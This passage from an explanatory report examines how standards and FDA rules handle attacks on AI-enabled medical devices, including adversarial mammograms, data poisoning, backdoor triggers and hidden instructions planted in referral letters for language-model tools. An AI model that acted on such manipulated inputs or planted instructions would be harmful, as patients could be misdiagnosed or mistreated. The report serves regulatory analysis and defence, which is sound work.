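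In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the programme's immediate suspension, but the state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that the trial was still in its first phase, in which a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. The system may not start new prescriptions or change a patient's treatment, and it must refer complex cases or conflicting information to a physician. These limits are more reassuring than anything the chatbot might say, provided they are enforced by ordinary software rather than by an instruction to the model.

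Doctors were still wary in July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Physician review is due to weaken if the trial goes well. In the second phase, a physician reviews each renewal soon after the system issues it. In the third, physicians review only a random sample, so a manipulated renewal could reach the pharmacy without a doctor seeing it.

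## Why general security and device risk guidance misses these attacks

Utah's limits on Doctronic apply to one trial in one state. Most manufacturers of medical AI work from general documents on device risk and IT security. Atmaca and colleagues concluded in their March 2026 review that these documents leave out attacks on the learned model.

The researchers assembled 76 standards and guidance documents, focusing on 2015 to 2025. They searched the libraries of the British Standards Institution, the engineering association IEEE, the European Commission and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators that issues shared advice. They then compared the documents with the EU's Medical Device Regulation and listed 18 gaps, including AI-specific security, biased training data and unclear risk classes.

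Atmaca and colleagues devote a single paragraph to the subject. They recommend adding data poisoning, model inversion and adversarial attacks to MDCG 2019-16, the EU's guidance on device cybersecurity. They also want monitoring that can detect abnormal behaviour and security breaches in real time once a device is in use. The last of their five general recommendations is for cybersecurity standards tailored to data-driven systems.

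The evidence for this broad conclusion is thin. The paper's table of gaps lists four documents under AI-specific security, including MDCG 2019-16 and the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001, and describes them as supporting technical documentation, risk files and postmarket procedures. It does not explain where any of them would fail against a particular attack. The review also compares everything with EU law, so its finding may not apply to the United States or Korea. In their separate search of academic papers, the researchers excluded work centred on "adversarial networks". They probably meant to exclude image generators like the one behind CT-GAN, but they could also have removed some relevant research on attacks.

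The review discusses the IMDRF's principles for good machine-learning practice and ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report on the robustness of neural networks. It also mentions ISO/TS 24971-2, a guide to machine learning and device risk that was then awaiting publication. However, the table places the robustness report under "risk management for AI failure" and "edge cases", not under security. A manufacturer that divides the work the same way could have its safety team test for blurred images and its security team test passwords, while nobody tests for images altered on purpose. The main text also omits three documents from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body. One of them, CR515, concerns machine learning. The other two, TIR57 and SW96, concern device security and matter a good deal to whether the finding holds.

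### The altered mammogram in a risk file

Suppose someone alters a mammogram so slightly that a radiologist can still see the tumour but the software scores the image as healthy. The manufacturer should have anticipated this attack before selling the software, and its main tool for that is ISO 14971, the standard for managing device risk.

ISO 14971 starts from a hazard, which is a possible source of harm, and works out how it could put a patient in a hazardous situation and what injury might follow. Pohjosaho, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *A modular risk management framework for integrating cybersecurity and patient safety*, describe the usual calculation:

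probability of harm = *P*₁ × *P*₂

Here *P*₁ is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and *P*₂ is the probability that it then leads to harm. The manufacturer uses the result and the severity of the injury to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

This method works well for unintentional errors, because a clinical trial can supply every number in the calculation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 6 in 1,000 women screened have cancer and the software misses 10 per cent of those cancers, so *P*₁ is 0.0006. If the radiologist overlooks half of the tumours the software missed, and treatment starts late as a result, *P*₂ is 0.5. The probability of harm is then 0.0003, or 3 in every 10,000 screenings.

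For the altered mammogram, *P*₁ depends on how often someone will tamper with the image of a woman who has cancer, which no trial can measure. A manufacturer that finds no past incidents could write "improbable", which might make the risk acceptable without further work. But attackers adapt, and a newly published method can quickly make a difficult attack easy. Pohjosaho and colleagues argue that ISO 14971 implicitly assumes that causes are not malicious and that someone can estimate their probabilities, and an attack satisfies neither assumption.

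*Consideration of Cybersecurity Risks in the Benefit-Risk Analysis of Medical Devices* (Freyer, Jahed et al., 2024) points out that the standard's 2019 edition does explicitly cover data and system security. It lists corrupted diagnostic information among the possible results of a breach, which fairly describes the altered mammogram. It also allows manufacturers to estimate cybersecurity risks in words, since numbers are often unavailable. A manufacturer can therefore rate a risk "possible" or "improbable" without giving a number, but it still needs a reason for choosing one word over the other.

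The obvious evidence to use is the software's accuracy in testing, which answers a different question. For an image *x* with correct label *y*, an ordinary test estimates

ordinary error = probability that *f*(*x*) ≠ *y*

whereas the attacker is interested in

error under attack = probability that *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y* for at least one permitted change *δ*.

The error under attack can never be lower than the ordinary error, because the attacker is allowed to leave the image unchanged, and it can be much higher. In the 2018 experiment by Finlayson and colleagues, the chest X-ray model's error rose from about 5 per cent to 100 per cent under the white-box gradient attack.

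A bigger trial does not show how often the software will fail under attack. If the software makes no serious mistake on 3,000 randomly chosen mammograms, the manufacturer can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of such mistakes is below about 1 in 1,000. That limit applies only to mammograms produced in the same way as those in the trial, so it does not cover images that someone has computed to fool the model.

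IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical software, does not close this gap either. It requires more rigorous work when a fault could cause more serious harm, but its tests check the software against written requirements. The mammogram software opens the file correctly, runs the model correctly and displays the model's score, so it passes every test unless a requirement covers altered images.

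### A valid file from a permitted user

General security frameworks start with the information an organisation wants to protect. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for managing information security, and the NIST Cybersecurity Framework groups the work into broad functions such as protecting systems and detecting incidents. Both are meant to preserve confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), integrity (nobody has improperly changed it) and availability (it is there when needed).

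How much the general guidance helps with the mammogram depends on how the attacker reached the image. If an outsider broke into the hospital's archive, the attack violated the integrity of a stored file, which the guidance covers reasonably well even though nobody wrote it with neural networks in mind.

A dishonest dermatologist who alters a photograph of a mole before uploading it is harder to guard against. The dermatologist has an account and is allowed to submit pictures. The file arrives exactly as sent, no data leaks, and the server keeps running, so the security log records a normal upload.

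A security team could sensibly extend the definition of integrity to include the correctness of the model's answer, but it would then need a way to check the answer, and neither framework provides one. Pohjosaho and colleagues describe both as governance frameworks, which set out desired outcomes and leave the engineering to others. Freyer and colleagues add that the NIST framework focuses on organisations, is not specific to medical devices and does not mention weighing a device's benefits against its risks.

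### Flawed components and learned weaknesses

A software bill of materials lists the components inside a product. If someone finds a flaw in a software library that reads image files, for example, the manufacturer can check its bills of materials to see which products contain that library. This search is possible because each entry in a public vulnerability database lists a component and its affected versions. US law now requires a bill of materials for connected devices, and the IMDRF expects these lists to help regulators judge the effect of a vulnerability.

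The altered mammogram can work as an attack even if the image library, the operating system and the machine-learning software are up to date and free of flaws, because the weakness lies in the parameters that the model learned. Training the same network on other patients produces somewhat different parameters and a somewhat different weakness, so there is no version number to look up. The database search that Hallajiyan and colleagues automated can therefore find ways to reach the model's input, but it can't show how the model would respond to false data.

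A bill of materials could still help if it named the pre-trained model inside each product. If an attack on one foundation model became known, a hospital could then check the products built on that model first. A vulnerability database entry stating that a model is vulnerable to small pixel changes would be less useful, because almost every ordinary image classifier fails under a strong enough attack. Buyers would need to know how large a change the model withstands, which vulnerability databases do not normally record.

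A programmer can often fix an ordinary software flaw by changing a few lines of code, and the manufacturer then checks that everything else still works. The nearest equivalent for a classifier is adversarial training, which can lower accuracy on unaltered images. The retrained classifier would be a noticeably different diagnostic test, so the manufacturer would have to validate it again on patients' data.

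In the EU, a significant change to the algorithm also requires a new conformity assessment, the review a device must pass before sale. According to Atmaca and colleagues, the rules do not explain in detail how to handle updates from retraining. While waiting for the assessment, a manufacturer could put a filter in front of the old model, but adaptive attacks have defeated filters before. A hospital could also switch the software off and let radiologists read mammograms alone, but going without the software would be less convenient for someone whose insulin doses come from an app.

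### Rating exploitability in place of probability

Defenders of the existing documents can answer much of this criticism well. The documents are deliberately technology-neutral because a standard that listed every known attack would soon be out of date. A competent team can treat an adversarial image as one more threat, and AAMI has already addressed the lack of a base rate for attacks.

AAMI's *Principles for medical device security* (2016), usually called TIR57, gives advice on managing security risk within the process that ISO 14971 requires. AAMI's *Standard for medical device security* (2023), or SW96, turned this kind of advice into requirements. An article by AAMI (2023) called it the first consensus standard with specific requirements for managing security throughout a product's life. SW96 covers risk analysis, patching, bills of materials and a process for handling security incidents,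 and its annexes include advice on threat modelling. According to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2023), the FDA recognised SW96 in November 2023 and encouraged manufacturers to use it.

Espinosa explains in *ISO 14971 vs AAMI TIR57* that SW96 uses exploitability instead of probability because a deliberate attacker has no failure rate. A team using SW96 asks how hard an attack would be, not how often it will happen. Espinosa runs a cybersecurity company, but Pohjosaho and colleagues give much the same reason for using exploitability in their own framework. They grade it by the access, skill and privileges an attacker would need. They also grade "timely observability", meaning whether anyone would notice the attack soon enough to respond.

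Their worked example is a networked infusion pump. In 2015, security researchers showed that someone on the hospital network could change the pump's drug library without logging in. The library sets the pump's upper and lower dose limits. Pohjosaho and colleagues rate exploitability as high and timely observability as low. Because the attack could hurt a patient, they pass it to the safety team, which uses the exploitability rating for *P*₁ and the observability rating for *P*₂. The safety team judges severity separately, on clinical grounds, and finds the risk unacceptable.

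The altered mammogram fits the same framework. The right-hand column below is an illustration and assumes an attacker who can change files in the hospital's archive.

| | Infusion pump | Altered mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | High: no login or special tools needed | Medium: needs access to the archive and a substitute model |
| Timely observability | Low: no alert when the dose limits change | Low: resembles an ordinary missed cancer |
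| Possible harm | Death or serious injury from a wrong dose | Late treatment of a cancer |
| Main control | Reject any change without a valid signature | Signed images, and a model trained to resist small changes |
| Test of the control | Send unsigned changes and confirm that the pump rejects them | Attack the model and measure how often it fails |

The strongest objection to the review is correct for teams that know about adversarial images. They can enter these images in the risk file today, rate them and choose controls without waiting for a new standard, much as Mitra and colleagues applied a general method of security analysis to false glucose readings.

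The rating is still a judgement, and converting it into a probability can make it look more precise than it is. Suppose low observability counts as 0.9. The mammogram's probability of harm is then 0.45 if medium exploitability counts as 0.5, but 0.009 if it counts as 0.01. A manufacturer that rejects severe risks above 1 in 100 would have to act in the first case and could release the product unchanged in the second. Pohjosaho and colleagues criticise other methods for producing risk values that look comparable but have different bases. That criticism partly applies to their own conversion, because they let each manufacturer define these scales.

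They also have little evidence that their framework improves products. They developed it in real device projects, but client confidentiality prevents them from publishing the results, and they reconstructed the pump example years after the discovery. The example does show that a team can deal with a malicious cause in an orderly way without frequency data.

### Missing details and missing methods

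A knowledgeable team could therefore supply some of the detail that Atmaca and colleagues found missing. Guidance is also scarce for threats that don't involve machine learning, such as stolen passwords. Freyer and colleagues reviewed 34 regulations, standards, technical reports and guidance documents from seven jurisdictions and international bodies to learn how manufacturers should account for cybersecurity when weighing a device's benefits against its risks. Although 23 of the documents discussed both cybersecurity and benefit-risk analysis, only eight offered a method or an example, and at least three of those eight had not been designed for cybersecurity.

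The missing detail still matters because manufacturers often fill in a risk file from a template. Pohjosaho and colleagues report that one technique, failure mode and effects analysis, now dominates. The analyst asks how each component might fail, how often, how badly and whether anyone would detect the failure. In the altered mammogram no component has failed in the usual sense, so these questions would not lead an analyst who has never heard of adversarial examples to consider one. Adding a short list of attacks to the general guidance would fix this with little effort, and Atmaca and colleagues recommend essentially that for MDCG 2019-16.

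A list would not supply a way to test the defence, and this is the main difference between the pump and the mammogram software. The pump's new requirement is to reject any change without a valid signature, which an engineer can test with a clear result. The mammogram software would need a requirement to resist altered images, but there is no agreed limit on the alterations and no agreed pass mark.

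EU law makes this harder. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce safety risks "as far as possible". Pohjosaho and colleagues consider that phrase meaningless for exploitability, because an adaptive attacker can always try something new. They would apply it only once a security problem has become a safety problem. The altered mammogram is a safety problem, so the duty applies in full. But the manufacturer cannot determine from that phrase how many missed cancers in ordinary patients to accept in exchange for more resistance to attacks.

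Security controls can also create new risks. In the pump example, the device returns to its last valid settings and sounds an alarm whenever a signature check fails. Pohjosaho and colleagues point out that an attacker could repeatedly send bad updates until the pump locks up and interrupts treatment. Mammogram software that rejects images that appear manipulated would have the same weakness, because an attacker could make genuine scans appear manipulated and delay the results. IEC 81001-5-1, a standard for the security of health software, acknowledges that security controls may conflict with safety requirements. It also allows manufacturers to manage security risk within ISO 14971 if they match up the terms of the two fields, but does not explain how.

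The review's central finding is therefore right about tests, repairs and vulnerability records, for which the general documents lack a method that would work for a learned model. The finding is too strong on risk analysis, because the general process can cover an adversarial image as long as someone thinks to include it.

### What triggers an incident report

A manufacturer could correct a poor risk estimate after sale if attacks appeared in incident reports. *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* (Jung and Son, 2026) compared ten laws and guidance documents from Korea, the United States and the EU. It found that all three jurisdictions define cybersecurity similarly, but device regulators mainly receive reports about harm to patients, while security agencies receive reports about vulnerabilities and stolen data.

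| | Event that requires a device report | Cyber incident that injures nobody |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Death, or an injury that is life-threatening, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent it; also a malfunction likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again | No report required specifically for cybersecurity |
| EU | An incident that led, might have led or might lead to death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat | No separate device report; some organisations must report under the NIS2 Directive, a general cybersecurity law |
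| Korea | Death or a life-threatening condition, a hospital admission or longer stay, lasting or significant disability, or a birth defect | Manufacturers must report an "electronic intrusion"; health-care providers may do so voluntarily |

Near misses can count under both US and EU rules, as long as someone recognises them as near misses. The US regulation covers dangerous malfunctions that have not yet hurt anyone, and the EU definition includes events that "might have led" to harm. Jung and Son's statement that cybersecurity incidents enter the mandatory US system only when they cause harm is therefore too strong. They quote only the US regulation's definition of a serious injury and leave out its coverage of malfunctions.

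Regulators can also act before anyone is hurt. In June 2019 the FDA and Medtronic disclosed that someone nearby might be able to change the settings of certain MiniMed insulin pumps by radio. Although no injuries had been confirmed, they advised patients to replace the older pumps. They could identify the affected models and the faulty radio link, but investigators of an adversarial attack on a mammogram may not find anything that specific.

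Suppose the radiologist notices the tumour and overrules the software. The woman gets her follow-up appointment and suffers no injury. The software's mistake might still count as a dangerous malfunction or a near miss. But if the manufacturer has stated that the product misses 10 per cent of cancers, one more missed cancer looks like normal performance. The radiologist has no particular reason to report it, and the altered image stays in the archive.

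If the radiologist misses the tumour too, the cancer may not be found until a later screening. The hospital might then report a serious injury, and the manufacturer would run the stored mammogram through the software again. The altered file would produce the same low score, so the miss would look like an ordinary software error. Jung and Son note that adverse-event databases use categories as coarse as "computer software problem", so even the report might be hard to find later.

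Korea's rules come closest to covering an attack that injures no one. Its Digital Medical Products Act defines an electronic intrusion as an act that affects the safety, efficacy or performance of a digital medical device by methods such as hacking, viruses or electromagnetic interference. The manufacturer must report an intrusion to the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety, health-care providers and users, even if it hurt no patient. An altered mammogram plainly affects the software's performance, but the attacker may have changed the image in the hospital's archive, and incidents that originate outside the device go to a different agency, the Korea Internet & Security Agency. It is also unclear whether a dermatologist who uploads a doctored photograph through an ordinary account has committed an intrusion.

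Privacy attacks are even less likely to appear in device records. An attacker who works out that a patient's scan was in the training data causes no physical injury, and the device performs normally. In the EU, the incident might fall under data protection law if anyone discovered it. Even Korea's broad definition may not apply, because learning something from a model's answers does not affect the model's safety, efficacy or performance.

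Under ISO 14971, manufacturers use information collected after sale to update their risk estimates, so the lack of records affects the next risk file. If hospitals record attacks as ordinary errors, the manufacturer sees no attacks, leaves its estimate at "improbable" and has no reason to pay for better defences. Another company developing a similar product will search the same databases and reach the same conclusion. Jung and Son describe a related problem before sale, when a team working only within ISO 14971 may give a security threat low priority because it expects no injury, so the threat becomes visible only after sale, if at all.

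They propose that hospitals report cybersecurity events to the national security agency and work with the manufacturer to flag any that fall outside the conditions it planned for. A standing committee of clinicians, engineers and security staff would decide which events could affect patients. They cite the US accreditation system for mammography centres, which dates from a 1992 law, as a precedent for expert review of individual facilities, although that system covers image quality, not security.

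Such a committee could compare a radiologist's doubts about a score with the archive's access logs, two kinds of information that different departments normally hold. But the reporting would be voluntary, and Jung and Son based the proposal only on documents, without interviewing hospitals or manufacturers. The committee could review only problems that someone had already noticed. To find an altered mammogram that nobody suspected, the hospital would need a routine check, such as comparing each file's digital fingerprint with one taken at the scanner.

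## United States: the FDA's rules and drafts

To sell an AI-enabled device in the United States, a manufacturer must satisfy one binding provision written specifically for security, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Congress passed it in December 2022, and it has applied to premarket submissions since 29 March 2023. The FDA's own documents on the subject are advice, drafts or requests for comment.

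### The duties in section 524B

The section covers any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software the manufacturer has validated, installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The FDA reads the internet condition broadly in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026). A device meets this condition even if nobody meant it to go online, so a USB port or a Bluetooth link is enough. Software that receives mammograms over a hospital network plainly qualifies.

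The manufacturer of a cyber device must:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including a procedure for disclosing them;
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and release patches on a regular schedule, or as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks;
- provide a software bill of materials that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

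Failing to meet the second duty is a prohibited act under the statute, and the FDA can add requirements by regulation. But the duties apply only to companies that make a submission, so a product authorised before March 2023 comes under section 524B only when its manufacturer applies to change it.

These duties concern software in general, so whether they cover a weakness that a model has learned is open to interpretation. The FDA defines a vulnerability as a weakness "that could be exploited", which fits a classifier that fails when someone slightly changes an image's pixels. Its definition of a threat is narrower and centres on unauthorised access to information, unauthorised changes to it and denial of service. That definition covers an outsider who alters a mammogram in the archive, but it may not cover a dermatologist who doctors a photograph before uploading it through an ordinary account.

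The FDA seems to think that section 524B covers attacks on the model. In a January 2025 draft, it presents its advice on poisoning and evasion as help in meeting the section's requirements. No final FDA guidance on cybersecurity states this explicitly.

### One mention of AI in the February 2026 guidance

*Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* is final but non-binding. The edition of 3 February 2026 replaced one from June 2025 and brought the text into line with quality-system rules that had taken effect the day before. It has five security objectives: authenticity (including integrity), authorisation, availability, confidentiality, and the ability to update and patch the device securely and promptly. To show how a device meets them, the FDA recommends that a submission contain these documents:

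| Document | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Risk management report | Threat model, security risk assessment, bill of materials, known vulnerabilities, unresolved software faults, and links from each risk to its tests |
| Measures and metrics | For example, how long the manufacturer takes to patch a vulnerability |
| Architecture views | Diagrams and explanations of the whole system, attacks that could harm many patients, the route for updates, and particular clinical uses |
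| Test reports | Tests of the security controls, searches for vulnerabilities, and attempts to break in |
| Labelling | What users need to know to run the device securely |
| Management plan | How the manufacturer will handle vulnerabilities after sale |

The document mentions artificial intelligence (AI) once in about 60 pages. That sentence says the five objectives may generally apply to many kinds of device, including those that contain AI and those that use cloud services, but it includes no measures specific to learned models.

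Some of the FDA's general advice applies well to attacks on models. The agency recommends assuming that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter data in transit, and the CT-GAN researchers intercepted scans in this way. It also recommends assessing security risk separately from the ISO 14971 safety assessment, based on how easily someone could exploit a weakness. A manufacturer that follows this advice cannot dismiss an altered mammogram as improbable just because nobody has reported one.

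The guidance includes the reasoning behind adversarial examples but applies it to an ordinary software fault. A fault that occurs only occasionally may be acceptable in normal use, but an attacker might learn what triggers it and make it happen continuously. The same reasoning, applied to a classifier's rare wrong answers, is an argument for attacking the model before sale as well as measuring its average accuracy.

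The FDA's advice on incoming data is less helpful. It warns that cryptographic authentication can show that data arrived unaltered but not that the data is valid, and it recommends checking that values fall within safe limits. Its example is a glucose sensor linked to an automated insulin pump, where false data could hurt a patient. But a false glucose reading of 200 mg/dL would pass any sensible limit check, and so would an adversarial mammogram, because each of its pixels has a normal value.

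Retraining creates a more serious problem. Suppose a manufacturer retrains its mammogram model on images from more hospitals, without changing the network's design or its connections. The guidance lists "a change to an algorithm" of this general kind among changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity. If the update needs a new submission, the manufacturer can provide much less paperwork, mainly its earlier plan with any changes, a statement about critical vulnerabilities and what it has done about them, and a bill of materials. But the new images could be poisoned, and the new parameters will have somewhat different weaknesses. Even an update made only to resist adversarial images could count as unlikely to affect cybersecurity.

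The FDA may have been thinking of ordinary code, and it reserves the option to consider known security concerns for any type of change. Still, it could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that addresses retraining separately.

The guidance gives privacy attacks little attention because, as the FDA explains in a footnote, it does not generally consider the loss of confidential health information a direct impact on a device's safety or effectiveness. Other laws, including HIPAA, may protect that information. The guidance would therefore mostly not cover an attack that reveals which patients were in a training set.

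### Seven risks in the January 2025 draft

The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) deals directly with attacks on models. Its security section is less than three pages long and lists seven "AI risks" that an attacker could cause or make worse. The table pairs these risks with the controls the FDA suggests.

| Risk | What an attacker might do | Suggested controls |
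|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Insert fake or altered data | Validate, authenticate and clean data; look for anomalies; use cryptographic hashes; adversarial training |
| Model inversion and stealing | Use forged or altered data to learn about the model or copy it | None listed separately |
| Model evasion | Alter inputs so that the model misclassifies them | Adversarial training; strict checks on inputs |
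| Data leakage | Exploit a vulnerability to reach sensitive training data or inputs | Access controls, encryption, removal of identifying details |
| Overfitting | Make the model fit its training data too closely, so that it copes badly with altered data | Differential privacy, secure multi-party computation, data authentication, watermarking, performance monitoring |
| Model bias | Skew the training data, plant a backdoor, or exploit a bias the model already has | The same as for overfitting |
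| Performance drift | Gradually shift the input data so that accuracy falls | None listed separately |

Poisoning, evasion, and inversion or stealing are attacks under the NIST taxonomy. Data leakage can result from an attack on the model or from an ordinary break-in to the server that stores the data. Overfitting, bias, and drift are usually unintentional faults.

The list is accurate, since the FDA does not call all seven items attacks, but it could still mislead a manufacturer. A manufacturer might record a fall in accuracy as "drift" without identifying whether the cause is a hospital's new scanner or someone changing the images. Recalibrating or retraining the model may fix the scanner problem, but retraining on images that someone has changed could make matters worse.

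The FDA's list includes backdoors only under model bias, where the agency describes a trigger that produces biased behaviour. A backdoor that hides pneumonia whenever an X-ray contains a small white square need not involve bias against any group, so a manufacturer checking for bias could easily miss it. The list also omits prompt injection, which is a large gap for devices that use language models, even though the FDA says the list is incomplete.

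Several of the controls are a poor match for the risks listed beside them. A cryptographic hash shows that a training file has not changed since the hash was calculated, so the false vaccine articles in the New York University experiment would pass that check if they were already in the dataset. Secure multi-party computation lets hospitals train a model together without showing one another their data, which also makes it harder to notice that one hospital's data is false. The FDA describes watermarking as a way to prove who owns a model, which might help after a theft but does not prevent bias.

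Adversarial training makes more sense against evasion than against poisoning, because it teaches a model to withstand altered inputs, not to recognise false labels. Here the FDA makes its most useful request, asking manufacturers to explain how they handled the trade-off between resisting attacks and staying accurate. The explanation for the hardened brain-tumour model would have to include its large loss of accuracy on unaltered tiles.

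### What would count as a test?

The draft asks manufacturers to add anything specific to AI to their threat model, risk assessment, labelling and other security documents. They should also provide a diagram and explanation of the security of the device's AI functions, describe their controls against data leakage, and explain how their testing suits the model's risks. The testing includes at least fuzz testing and penetration testing.

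In fuzz testing, engineers feed software malformed or unexpected data to see whether it fails. This can reveal, for example, that a damaged image file crashes the program. Fuzz testing is a poor way to find adversarial examples, which are valid files with carefully chosen changes. A fuzzing tool could also add random noise to valid images, but this affects a classifier far less than an adversarial change of the same size.

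Penetration testers try to find and exploit weaknesses as an attacker would. The draft's minimum does not require them to attack the model itself. A tester who understands machine learning could do so, but a test of only the passwords and the server would also count as a penetration test. The February 2026 guidance asks for the scope, duration and methods of every penetration test.

These two tests are only a minimum under the draft. The manufacturer also has to explain why its testing suits the model, so an FDA reviewer could reject a submission for an image classifier that nobody had tested with adversarial images. That decision would depend largely on the reviewer, because the draft does not specify how strong the attack should be, what the attacker should know, which methods to use or how often the model may fail.

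These choices can decide the result. In the pathology study, the ordinary ResNet still ranked kidney cancers well under the weakest attack but did worse than guessing under the strongest. A manufacturer that chose its own attack strength could truthfully report either result.

The FDA reasonably sets no single pass mark, since a limit that suits a mammogram may make no sense for a glucose reading. But the same draft is far more demanding about ordinary accuracy. The FDA asks for a study protocol, a justified sample size, results for relevant groups of patients and types of equipment, and success criteria that the manufacturer sets in advance and defends on clinical grounds. The manufacturer usually proposes the numbers, and the FDA judges them.

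The agency could handle attacks in the same way. Before testing, a manufacturer would state which changes to an image it considers realistic, how it will search for harmful ones and what failure rate it would accept. This would stop the manufacturer from choosing an easy attack after seeing the results, though it would not settle what the right failure rate is.

Monitoring after sale would not fill the gap. The draft describes plans for detecting changes in patients, input data and performance, but the FDA generally doesn't require such a plan for a 510(k) submission, the route for a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Monitoring could reveal an attack that affected hundreds of patients, but it would probably miss a single altered scan, for the same reason that incident reports would.

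Buyers might learn little about the testing. The FDA recommends that public summaries include the type of model, its training data and how the manufacturer will update it, but does not specifically recommend including the results of attacks on the model.

### Still a draft

The draft is marked "Not for Implementation", and there was no sign of a final version by early December 2026. The FDA received 48 submissions on the draft before comments closed in April 2025, according to Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance*. MedTech Dive reported that the agency put the final version on its B-list for fiscal 2026, meaning it would finish the document only if resources allowed.

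On 1 October 2026, the FDA moved the draft guidance up to its top priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Being on the list does not guarantee publication that year, and one of the seven final documents on it was carried over from the previous year. The FDA will also have to update the draft's security section because it relies throughout on the 2023 edition of the cybersecurity guidance, which the agency has since replaced twice.

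BioWorld reported that device makers were wary of the draft (*Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*). According to Medmarc, some commenters thought the draft covered too much and asked whether it should apply only to advanced types of AI.

The draft partly repeats existing guidance. Its security section restates the five objectives and, for detailed controls, refers manufacturers to the general guidance, which already recommends fuzz and penetration testing. The seven risks and the request to explain the trade-offs of adversarial training are new. The FDA could cut the repetition and use the space to describe a test of the model.

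### What reviewers ask in practice

FDA reviewers already seem to be asking about AI security before the draft is final. The law firm Hogan Lovells, which advises manufacturers, reports a "dramatic increase" in security questions specific to AI devices. In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the firm links the increase to the draft and to AAMI CR515, a report on machine-learning security that the FDA has recognised. Its examples of the questions concern data management, data poisoning and access to personal data.

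Some of the firm's clients were surprised to receive such questions about products with only a USB port, or products for which the FDA had never requested security documents. Clients with USB-only products should probably have expected the questions, because the FDA reads section 524B broadly. The section also requires applicants to submit the information the FDA requests to establish that a cyber device is secure, so a reviewer can ask about poisoning without relying on the draft.

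This is one law firm's observation. The firm provides no figures or copies of the questions, and it has a commercial interest in telling manufacturers that regulation is becoming harder. Still, the observation is plausible and suggests that the FDA's practice is ahead of its final guidance. None of the firm's examples involves altered inputs, so it is unclear whether reviewers also ask manufacturers to attack their own classifiers. Hogan Lovells calls the draft and CR515 together a "comprehensive framework", which is too generous because the draft leaves the main test undefined.

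Because the FDA reviews submissions one at a time, manufacturers also learn its expectations through questions about their own products. Competitors and hospitals normally do not see these questions, so two companies with similar products could face different ones without knowing it.

### Software that the FDA does not review

The FDA does not review some software that advises doctors, because it falls outside the legal definition of a device. The agency's final guidance on clinical decision support, issued in January 2026, explains which programs are exempt. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, an exempt program must support a health professional in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease, as well as meet the conditions mentioned earlier on medical images and independent review.

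According to Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026), the guidance also describes cases of enforcement discretion, in which the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements. Legal 500 adds that a new feature or a single marketing claim can change the regulatory analysis even if the technology stays the same.

Section 524B does not apply to a program outside the definition, and the manufacturer makes no premarket submission, so nobody at the FDA sees a threat model or a test report. A language model that reads a patient's notes and suggests treatments to a doctor could qualify for this exemption, depending on how it presents its reasons. Someone could manipulate such a tool with a hidden line in a referral letter. An image classifier has to go through review, although attacking one may take far more technical skill.

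The exemption makes sense if the doctor can catch the program's mistakes, but a doctor's review is a weaker safeguard against deliberate manipulation. In the neurocritical care experiment, most of the physicians misled by the compromised assistant noticed nothing unusual. The study did not test whether showing the basis for each recommendation would have helped. It might expose an invented guideline if the doctor looked up the source. But if hidden text made the program omit an allergy, the stated reasons could all be correct, and the doctor would have to check the original record to find the omission.

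### The discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, which carries less weight than draft guidance, on medical devices that use generative AI, the type of model that produces text or images. According to Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, its 26 questions fall into five categories: risk, evaluation before sale, monitoring after sale, files on foundation models, and AI agents. Neither manipulation nor security is among these categories or the topics listed in the FDA's announcement (FDA, 2026), so both would have to be raised under another topic.

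Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the two scales in the risk proposal. One runs from software that only informs people to software that acts by itself, and the other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. An agent that can cancel a follow-up scan would rank higher on the first scale than a program that summarises the patient's record. This ranking also makes sense for security, since a hidden instruction can do more damage if the software can act on it.

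The proposed evaluation resembles the way doctors qualify. A device would first be tested on benchmarks of its clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication. The manufacturer would then confirm its performance in realistic conditions, for example by running it alongside normal care or on simulated patients. The FDA's reason is that nobody can test every question people might ask such a device.

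This method could easily miss an attack. Standard benchmarks did not detect the language models poisoned with vaccine misinformation, and they would detect a backdoor only if a question contained its trigger. A trial alongside normal care would involve few hostile letters, if any. Language models, unlike human doctors, need to be tested on whether they ignore instructions hidden in white text. The FDA could add this to the proposal's tests of safety behaviour without changing the rest.

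Device master files on foundation models could also help with security. These files let a supplier give the FDA confidential information about a component without disclosing it to the companies that use the component. If a foundation model's file included the sources of its training data and a record of who could change its parameters, the FDA could investigate the supplier of a poisoned model in ways a single hospital cannot. National Law Review reports that monitoring may have to cover the underlying foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own product.

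Any new system is still some time away. The FDA had received more than 500 comments by November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and says it aims to issue formal guidance later. A legal analysis, Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026), concludes that the approach would almost certainly require Congress to change the law.

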